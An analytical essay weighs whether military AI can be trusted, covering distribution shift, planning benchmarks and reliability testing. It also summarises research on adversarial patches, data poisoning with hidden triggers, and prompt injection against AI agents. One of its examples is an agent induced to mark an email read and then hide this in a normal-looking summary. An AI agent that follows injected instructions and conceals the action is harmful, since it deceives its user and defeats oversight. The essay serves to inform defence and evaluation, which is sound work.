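An enemy can change what is in front of another army's camera with a printed patch, paint or patterned clothing, though he can seldom edit the camera's pixels directly. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026), by the defense analyst Paul Scharre, mentions an experiment in which stickers on a test track made a Tesla swerve into the oncoming lane. Other sensors have the same problem, and researchers have made laser-ranging systems report obstacles that weren't there.

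Data poisoning takes place earlier, while the model is learning. An attacker slips altered examples into the training data to give the finished model a backdoor. The model then behaves normally until it meets a trigger the attacker chose. Ordinary tests don't include the trigger, so a poisoned model can pass them. Scharre warns that some of these alterations are undetectable. Language models learn from trillions of words, far more than any staff could read. An attacker still has to get the altered examples into the training set, which is presumably easier with text from the public web than with an air force's own radar recordings.

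Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a language model reads during a task, such as an email, a web page or an intercepted message. The model receives its user's instructions and this text as one stream of tokens, and relies only on its training to determine which instructions to follow. A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction may write a misleading summary. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, may delete files or send them to the attacker. Exposure to such attacks is growing quickly. Michael Aaron Cody (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service has had more than 1.7 million users since December 2025, though Cody worries more about careless users than about deceptive inputs.

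### Why skeptics think war is different from commerce

In HSToday's *Beyond the Sandbox*, Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University makes the skeptics' argument that machine learning performs well on familiar patterns but falters on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs. Because opponents in war shape conditions to mislead, he calls this brittleness "a strategic liability". He adds that developers often test military AI in simulations with scripted adversaries, so success there is weak evidence of how it will perform in the real world.

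The argument is stronger when stated in terms of error rates. A company mostly cares about a system's average error on its customers' inputs, while an enemy looks for the worst input he can produce and uses it repeatedly. A network that is wrong about one picture in a million is excellent for sorting holiday photographs, but if an enemy finds a pattern that triggers the error and paints it on all his trucks, the network may be wrong about every truck.

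Businesses also face adversaries, such as the spammers and credit-card thieves who probe automated filters every day. But a bank sees its losses quickly and adjusts, whereas an army may not encounter its enemy's best trick until the first day of a war, because the enemy had good reason to save it.

Bailey wants readiness tests that include deception, and Scharre wants security testing to speed up along with adoption. Neither concludes that armed forces should do without AI. Both make the readiness claim without using it to predict when AGI will arrive.

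### Defenses for vision systems

The oldest defense that still works is adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on inputs altered to fool it, labeled with the right answers. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network remained badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the attacked images it got wrong.

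Many later defenses did well in their inventors' tests and then failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences with variants of simple, known attacks. Defenses for language models were still failing this way in 2025. Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past 12 recent defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported near-zero success rates for attackers. The inventors had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks, or against weak ones not adapted to the new defense.

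Adversarial training has held up better than most of these defenses, within limits. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four strong robust classifiers on photographs of a thousand kinds of object. The best classified 79.7% of clean images correctly, but only 62.3% under a standard attack that made invisible changes of up to 4 parts in 255 to each pixel value. The weakest fell from 71.0% to 42.2%.

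Such training also protects only against the kind of change it includes. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, one labeling an image a lion, for instance, and the other a garbage truck. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority view of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each network matched it about half the time. The two networks' average had to be 50%, because exactly one of them agreed with the viewer on every image. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. An enemy with paint and canvas doesn't have to keep his changes invisible, so a military buyer needs to know more than how well a network handles tiny changes.

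In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which funded research on defenses and public tools to test them. Its successor in this area, the 24-month SABER program, is meant to test the weapons themselves by building a team that attacks autonomous ground and air vehicles in realistic exercises, combining deceptive inputs with other methods. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), SABER's manager says that nobody has a well-developed way to check AI systems already in the field for these weaknesses. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract under the program, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). SABER does not cover language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence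 for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

### Prompt injection against language-model agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which the security company Gray Swan tested AI agents. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models of late 2025. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant about urgent mail, and the attacker had to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and then give the user a normal-looking summary.

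Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, because competitors could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action to aim for. But an attacker needs only one success, and at least one attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

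If each prompt injection attempt had an independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.5% and 200 attempts, that is 63%. Real attempts are not independent. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 when it worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Independent attempts at that rate would reach 86% by the tenth try, but the actual figure was 78.6% by the 200th. Some situations were evidently much harder to exploit than others. Safeguards reduced the figure at 200 attempts to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment no attempt worked. A single figure for vulnerability to prompt injection therefore means little without the task and the number of attempts.

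Add-on defenses vary just as much in how well they work. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.4, on long computing jobs with hostile instructions planted in files and program output. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded, and no model openly refused in more than 1% of runs. In a set of especially vulnerable cases, separate programs that screen for dangerous text lowered the success rate only from 58.2% to about 44%. Firmer standing instructions to the model lowered it to 14.3%, though some models then did their legitimate work worse. These attacks came from a prepared catalogue of 56 scenarios, and Nasr and colleagues found that such defenses often fail once the attacker adapts.

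### Laboratory attacks, field conditions and countermeasures

One reply to the skeptics is that opponents deceive people too. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used dummy tanks and landing craft to mislead German intelligence. Scharre compares the weaknesses of AI to optical illusions and human biases, although he adds that the AI weaknesses occur in "alien machine intelligences that we do not fully understand." The comparison is fair, but human lookouts differ from one another, whereas ten thousand drones may carry the same network, so a pattern that fools one could fool them all. But engineers can also correct all the drones at once, when they know what went wrong.

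A better-supported reply is that attacks that work on a computer often fail outdoors. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports tests of patches on two older object detectors. Pasted into a digital image, the patches cut one detector's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55. Printed and placed in a real scene, they cut it only to 0.88, so printing removed about four-fifths of the effect. Printing weakened the patches about as much against the other detector. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) found that a patch's performance could differ by up to 64% between digital and physical tests, even after they matched the conditions as closely as they could.

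Attackers are learning to make patches work in the physical world. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a detection system that easily recognized volunteers without patches failed to detect them at all when they wore printed ones. Defenders have also had some success in physical tests. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), two defenses neutralized a printed patch, but a third, which did well on digital images, tended to mistake people for patches. The laboratory results therefore overstate the danger of any particular patch, but they don't show that patches can't be made to work.

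RAND's Zhang and colleagues examined what a competent enemy would do in a scenario where one side searches for a valuable target with cameras, radar and intercepted signals, and the other tries to hide it. They concluded that adversarial attacks for hiding objects are hard to design and deploy, that cheaper and more effective ways of hiding often exist, and that the danger to the Defense Department is smaller than academic research implies. Combining sensors reduces the danger further, since a colored pattern that fools a camera will not necessarily fool radar. They add that an enemy with enough access to the network to alter images directly could do more destructive things there. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) likewise calls strong cyber defense the first line of defense against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

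The RAND study left out decoys, which could be the greater problem. An enemy who wants to cause false alarms doesn't have to hide anything. Real targets are rare, so even a modest rise in false alarms can occupy everyone who checks them, until commanders start to ignore the system.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that every weapon meets countermeasures. In the Second World War, both sides kept finding ways to defeat each other's radio and radar, and the advantage went to whichever side noticed a failure and replaced the equipment faster. Zhang and colleagues estimate that engineers would need days or weeks to develop a fix for a deceived AI system and hours to install the new software. The weak point is detecting the attack, which they say takes a highly variable amount of time and depends on luck, spot checks or statistical warnings. Radar operators can often tell when their equipment is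 being jammed, whereas a deceived classifier may return an ordinary answer with high confidence. The comparison with radar therefore supports using AI where people will soon discover its errors, but gives less support for using it in decisions that nobody can reverse.

### Whether more capable models are harder to fool

Among models available at the same time, capability is a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared 13 models' scores on a hard science exam with how often attacks on them succeeded. They found a correlation of −0.31, which could be due to chance in a sample that small. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 using a different exam. A developer's training methods seem to matter more than a model's general ability.

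Leading models have become much harder to fool. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. By the autumn, attacks saved from the Gray Swan competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). To test whether the problem was solved, their team at Google DeepMind then had AI models search for new attacks. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted 150 attempts.

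| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon looked invulnerable until it faced an equally capable attacker, which succeeded in about a third of the scenarios when allowed up to 320 tries (66% resistance). Still, defense has gained on offense among Gemini models. When each model attacked a copy of itself, resistance was 17% for 3.6 Flash, 82% and 73% for the next two models, and 87% for Argon. Some of that gain may reflect size, since Flash is Google's line of faster and cheaper models.

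Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google normally runs outside the model, so the deployed product should do better than these results. The attacker's goal was also a harmless but irrelevant action, such as logging a patient's pulse during a tutoring task. The researchers chose such actions to measure whether a model keeps to its user's instructions, and a model might have refused an obviously destructive one.

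The last three models in the table are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. They do well on standard tests of ability but resisted almost none of the attacks. For an armed force that wants to run a model on its own hardware, the easiest models to obtain may therefore be among the easiest to hijack. The DeepMind team concludes that developers should probably not rely on hardening the model alone and should add other defenses. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that also limit what an agent can do. For example, an agent that reads intercepted enemy messages doesn't need the ability to send messages.

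## Performance when conditions differ from the training data

An AI system can also fail when nobody is trying to fool it, for example because snow has fallen or the enemy has bought new trucks. These failures come from distribution shift, and skeptics can cite examples from military systems, whereas the evidence on adversarial inputs comes mostly from laboratories.

### Three ways the data can change

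Let x be an input, such as an aerial photograph, and y the right answer, such as "tank". The training examples come from a probability distribution P_train(x, y), and the cases a system meets in use come from another, P_use(x, y). When engineers test a classifier f on examples they held back, they estimate

A_train = the probability that f(x) = y when (x, y) comes from P_train

A test measures how often an AI system is correct on test cases, but an army needs to know how often it will be correct in use. A large enough test measures both if the two sets of cases come from the same distribution, but if the distributions differ, the test score no longer predicts accuracy in use.

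Sometimes the inputs change but the right answers don't. A tank covered in snow looks different but is still a tank. Suppose a recognizer is right 90% of the time in clear conditions and 30% of the time in snow. If 5% of the test pictures contain snow, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 87%. In a winter campaign where 80% of the pictures contain snow, the same software's accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%.

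Conditions can also differ from the training data in how often each kind of object appears. Suppose a recognizer detects 90% of tanks and mistakes 5% of trucks for tanks. On a training range where half the vehicles are tanks, about 95% of its "tank" labels are right. On a highway where one vehicle in 50 is a tank, only 27% are right, because there are so many trucks that the mislabeled ones outnumber the detected tanks. Overall accuracy still rises slightly, from 92.5% to 94.9%, because the recognizer is better at identifying trucks than tanks and nearly all the vehicles are now trucks, so a tester who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the problem.

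Finally, the correct label for an input can change. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, and Ukraine has captured some of Russia's, so tanks with the same outline can be hostile in one place and friendly in another. A sharper camera would help only if it could pick out markings. More pictures of tanks won't fix the problem unless somebody also corrects the labels.

### Why war supplies little suitable data

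Armed forces often have many images of one kind and very few of any other. Missy Cummings gave this explanation in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021). Developers of driverless cars can send out more cars to film pedestrians from every angle, but nobody can do that with Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. Militaries have plenty of satellite and drone pictures taken from above but few from other angles, which were less useful on the battlefield. Some researchers fill the gap with synthetic images generated from real ones, but these vary only in ways that somebody thought to include.

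A military may be unable to train AI on footage it already owns. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, had access to several years of recordings that its team could not use. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the program, told The Wire China in 2026 that the recordings sat in cupboards and would not work with current systems. Volunteers from the armed services labeled new images inconsistently, and some became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labeling alone.

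The war in Ukraine has made training data much less scarce, at least for that war. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would train targeting models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the conflict. But such footage becomes outdated when the enemy changes how its equipment looks. After Ukrainian drones raided Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb, the Russians repainted aircraft and laid tires on them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (2026). Footage of Russian armor in Ukrainian fields would also be of limited help in recognizing a Chinese destroyer.

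### The cases skeptics cite

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the best-known case in December 2021. Engineers had trained an experimental target-recognition system on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. They then tested it on data from another sensor, which was used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the system was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%.

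The gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy worried Simpson more than the low accuracy did. A network's confidence comes from the same training as its answers, so it can be just as wrong on unfamiliar data. This weakens one of the better remedies for hallucination, having a model decline to answer when its confidence is low. Here the confidence was high, so an operator would have had no warning.

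This case is well known but provides limited evidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so readers can't tell from Simpson's account which change made the program perform worse. He also gave only round figures, for one experimental program. He blamed the choice of training data rather than the algorithm, and he did not think the Air Force should stop pursuing AI for target detection.

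According to Phil Root of DARPA, engineers in the agency's Squad X program spent six days training a detector on Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one walked up behind a fir tree he had stripped. Root told the story to Paul Scharre for the book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) retells it.

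The Marines were trying to deceive the detector, but they didn't need to know its weights. It had learned what a walking person looks like, and a somersaulting person looks different. The test is weak evidence about AI in general, however, because it involved eight Marines on a single day and a detector trained on six days of data. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result did not represent what AI could do in 2023.

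Project Maven provides better evidence because it was a working system. Skeptics repeat figures from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary of that report, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. Air Force Times gives the last figure as below 30% and applies it to bad weather and poor visibility generally. Neither article includes the soldiers' accuracy in snow, which was presumably also lower than 84%. The figures therefore show that Maven did much worse in snow, but not how much worse it was than soldiers in the same conditions.

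Manson later reported that Maven's algorithms had become good enough in the desert, but that their accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms couldn't recognize tanks, or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage. American staff then gathered satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and had the vendors retrain the algorithms, which Manson described as overnight work in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

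The scores recovered, though skeptics who quote the 30% seldom mention this. But gathering enough images took time, and a commander may need the system most in the opening days of a war. This suggests that distribution shift in a target recognizer can be repaired, but with a delay, and how much the delay matters depends on how fast the war moves.

To prepare for the next change in conditions, American forces began collecting images of Chinese vessels in 2023, and they later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson nonetheless told The Wire China that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". On a drone boat with a single camera, a drop of ocean spray can interrupt the tracking. She also reported that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on American drones, but she partly blamed late software, bureaucratic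 infighting and the difficulty of fitting one program to many kinds of drone, which aren't failures of machine learning.

### Drones over Ukraine

The newest field evidence comes from Ukraine, where results have improved quickly. Early in 2024, Breaking Defense reported that neither side's AI-assisted drones seemed to have made a measurable difference after more than four months at the front. Russia appeared to have switched off the AI guidance on its Lancet drones. By October 2025, the US Army War College's War Room put the strike accuracy of small piloted drones with AI at around 80%, compared with 30–50% before. According to Trench Art, AI guidance spread in 2026 to larger, longer-range drones, and it now lets them hit their targets when jamming cuts the link to the operator.

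Most of that success is in following a target that a person has already chosen. The operator marks a truck on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last part of the flight. This is easier than finding a truck, and probably less exposed to distribution shift, because the software can match each frame of video against the one before. A truck covered in snow, for example, was already covered when the operator marked it. The range at which drones can recognize and lock on to a target has also grown, from 300 meters to an average of 1 kilometer in combat, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS.

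AI still does poorly at finding targets without human help. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds drones for the front, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half" of targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works in massive offensives, where vehicles are in the open. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see, even though the models had been trained on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. CSIS, by contrast, credits the software with countering camouflage and decoys that fool the human eye. But it also warns that the models need continuous new data as the enemy adapts, so both accounts may be right at different times.

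Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, claims that his model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty, and he expects the next version to match the best pilots. The percentages he showed Euromaidan Press, displayed over images of vehicles, were the model's own confidence scores. The Air Force's recognizer had confidence scores of 90% when it was right a quarter of the time, so a buyer would need to know how often the labels from Hipp's model were correct.

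In August 2026, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* discussed an unconfirmed report that ten drones had chosen and killed Russian soldiers without human input in a test around mid-2024. If the report is true, somebody was willing to trust the software. But the report included no count of what the drones missed or hit by mistake, so it can't show whether that trust was justified.

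### Block-stacking and disguised names

A target recognizer performs one narrow task, while a language model might cope better with unfamiliar conditions because it can reason about them. Researchers have tested this with planning problems. The standard problem is Blocksworld, in which a program must restack labeled blocks into a required arrangement, moving one block at a time.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, on block-stacking problems in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (September 2024). It solved 97.8% of 600 problems with three to five blocks, compared with 62.6% for the best ordinary language model. Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches systematically through possible moves, solved all 600, taking about a quarter of a second on each. On 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks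 and needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.63%.

Longer plans give a model more chances to slip, but this doesn't explain so large a fall. Take nine steps as typical of the smaller problems. If o1-preview had made errors at a constant rate per step, its success rate on plans of 30 steps would have been

0.978^(30/9) ≈ 93%

The model must have made errors much more often on the larger problems. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had limited how much reasoning the preview version could do, which may have caused part of the drop in its score.

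A cleaner test of changed inputs keeps a problem's logic and replaces its words. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects in the smaller problems, o1-preview's success rate fell from 97.8% to 52.8%, and with random strings of letters it fell to 37.3%. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* on problems about moving packages by truck and plane, where disguised names cut the rate from 94% to 52%. The classical planner still scored 100% on all of these problems because it does not use the meanings of the words. The team also gave o1-preview 100 block problems with no solution. The model recognized 27 as impossible and wrote complete plans for 54.

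These results were a fair basis for skepticism in 2024, but later models have overturned most of them. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since updated with 2026 models, used 360 newly created problems of eight kinds, including block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks. The table shows how many problems each system solved.

| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
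|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Disguising the names cut performance by 41% for DeepSeek-R1 but by less than 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's record of its reasoning showed that it often recognized a familiar puzzle despite the disguise, which could have helped it on four of the eight kinds. On the four kinds it never recognized, disguising the names reduced the total solved by only seven problems. This is good evidence that the newer model relies much less on familiar wording. Its results still varied by kind of puzzle. It solved all 45 problems of one kind but only 16 of 45 of another, on which the classical planner solved 31.

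Even Fast Downward no longer leads on some problems. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) compared it with GPT-5.2 on 48 block-stacking problems chosen to be very hard for classical planners. GPT-5.2 solved all 48, and Fast Downward solved 13 within its 300-second limit.

The remaining weakness is unpredictable failure, which is harder to plan around than a low score. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Gemini 3 Pro could handle over 100 goal blocks, while classical planners stalled at about 25. As the problems grew further, the model entered what they call a "zone of instability", in which it solved one problem perfectly and failed on the next. It may fail by producing a plan that doesn't work, whereas a classical planner usually fails by running out of time, so its user knows it hasn't produced a plan.

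In all these studies, a separate program checked every plan against the puzzle's complete rules and caught the bad ones. An army could build such a checker for loading trucks or scheduling fuel, where the rules are known, but not for a river crossing under fire, because no list of rules covers what the enemy will do.

### The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a paper that introduced a test of the same name from the ARC Prize Foundation. The test comes closer to real unfamiliarity than block-stacking problems, which come with their rules written out. It puts a model in a series of small game-like environments, where the model has to explore, work out how things behave, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. The score measures how efficiently the model learns each environment, based on how many actions it uses compared with people. When the test appeared in March 2026, humans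 could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. The 70.3% figure is from ARC Prize's announcement, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

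The two setups differ in what a model retains between requests. According to ARC Prize, a model on the standard setup carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. This difference can change scores a lot. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the standard setup, and The Decoder attributed the low score to the loss of the model's reasoning after every action. A military buyer would be buying a model together with the software around it and should test the two together, so neither setup gives the "true" score for that buyer.

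This rise is evidence against the view that AI systems can handle only what their training data contained. Astra had to discover how each environment worked, and ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. It did this during the game, whereas Maven's recognizers needed new images and more training before they could identify tanks in snow. The ability to learn within a task could be an answer to distribution shift in work such as making sense of an enemy's new radio procedure.

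How far the ability extends is less clear. According to the paper that introduced ARC-AGI-3, models had become able to overfit earlier versions of the test as training data came to target them. Developers had months to practice on games of this type, so the type may have become familiar even though each hidden game was new. A good score on one test of novelty has also been a poor predictor of the score on the next. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%.

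Mistakes in the games also matter less than mistakes in war. A player can press a button to see what it does and lose only a little efficiency, but a drone can't fire at a truck to find out whether it is an ambulance. Carchidi borrows a comparison between a trustworthy model and an all-terrain car, which has to cope with bumpy roads (faulty data), bad weather (unfamiliar data) and GPS tampering (attacks). Of these, ARC-AGI-3 tests only unfamiliar data. Its images are clean and complete, whereas a military model may have to identify a tank that fills only a few pixels of a blurred picture, and reasoning can't recover the missing detail.

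The models with the best scores also could not run on a small drone. Most developers in Ukraine fit their software onto a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a playing card, according to Euromaidan Press. Running Astra through the ARC-AGI-3 test cost $19,000 on the adapted setup and $26,000 on the standard one. Several smaller models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%, scored below 6% in the autumn of 2026, and even these are probably far too large for a drone's computer.

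## How much reliability is demanded and whether it can be tested

A test score is useful to a military buyer only if the buyer knows what score the job requires. Skeptics usually ask for a very high one. Craig Martell wanted five nines (99.999%) from a model that explains equipment to soldiers. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets a much higher standard for safety-critical systems. Carchidi quotes its judgment that the gap between 95% and 99.99999999% (one failure in ten billion) is "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

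George Pappas, who chaired the committee behind that report, gave a target of one failure in a billion in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*. He said that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97%. His target is ten times looser than the report's, which suggests that both figures illustrate the size of the gap and were not calculated for a particular machine.

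How strict Martell's standard is also depends on what is counted. Aviation regulators count catastrophic failures per hour of flight. A drone that classifies 30 video frames a second makes 108,000 judgments an hour, so five nines per frame could be a lax standard, since the drone would still make about one error every hour. For a chatbot that answers 100 questions a day, five nines is strict, because it would allow one error in about three years.

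The words "statistical learning alone" matter too, because engineers build very reliable systems from less reliable parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. Carchidi considers a version of this in which designers accept that machine learning will always make errors and isolate it from the rest of the system. He replies that an error-prone part threatens the whole system if other parts depend on it and adds little if they don't.

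That dilemma leaves out a useful arrangement in which a network proposes an action and a simpler program with known rules can block it. The network does valuable work, but its errors get through only if the checker misses them too. This is close to the neuro-symbolic AI that Carchidi wants the government to fund. It doesn't work everywhere, because a rule-based checker needs rules that cover the situation, and if the checker is instead a second network trained on the same pictures, the two will often fail together.

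Carchidi's own account of the history shows how hard that last condition is to meet. In 1983 DARPA began a ten-year program to build intelligent military machines, largely from rules that people wrote by hand. A year later, critics warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that such systems would act inappropriately in situations their designers had not anticipated. A proof that a program follows its rules is valuable, but it can't show that the rules cover everything an enemy might do.

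### Comparing the machine with the people who do the job now

Armies don't require soldiers to be 99.999% reliable. Under a relative standard, a system passes if it and its operators together do better than the people now doing the job. According to figures Bloomberg reported for Project Maven, soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time. A system that managed 90% would fail every absolute standard above, but it would make over a third fewer errors than the soldiers.

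Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard because AI fails in unfamiliar ways. Their objection is strong against a comparison that only counts errors. Suppose that, among 100 vehicles, soldiers miss 16 tanks, while a machine misses eight tanks and reports two buses as tanks, and both buses are attacked. If a commander counts a missed tank as one unit of harm and an attack on a bus as 20, the machine's 10 errors do 8 + 2 × 20 = 48 units of harm, three times as much as the soldiers' 16 errors.

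A relative standard can answer this objection if testers weight each kind of error by its harm, though people will disagree about the weights. The standard also requires measuring how well humans do the job under the same conditions. The published accounts of Maven's poor results in snow don't include that comparison.

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It doesn't set a maximum error rate or a standard based on human performance. A single error rate for every weapon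 would make little sense, since the acceptable failure rate for a decoy differs from that for a missile. But without any number, each program has to decide how much testing is enough. The department last updated the directive in January 2023, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered it to write a new version.

### How many trials a reliability claim needs

JASON included verifiability among the "ilities" that deep learning lacked, and some simple statistics show how serious that is. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is

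(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers usually want 95% confidence, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for a small p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, for example, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The table shows how many failure-free trials each claim would require.

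| Success rate to show | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 5 hours |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 99.999% (five nines) | 300,000 | 7 months |
| 99.9999999% (nine nines) | 3 billion | 5,700 years |
| 99.99999999% (ten nines) | 30 billion | 57,000 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to demonstrate 99.999% reliability from 300,000 to about 474,000. A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 100,000 trials has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure, while one that fails once in a million has a 74% chance. Showing that a system is unreliable takes far fewer trials. If it fails 1% of the time, 300 trials have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure.

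Aircraft designers establish nine nines by testing the parts, analyzing how they can fail and calculating the failure rate of the whole, because no engineer can establish it by counting failures. Engineers have no accepted way to calculate a neural network's failure rate from its weights, so the missing guarantee matters most for the strictest targets. At five nines, whether engineers can run enough tests depends on the job. Software can put 300,000 typed questions to a language model within days, if somebody has written the questions and can check the answers, but nobody can test-fire 300,000 missiles.

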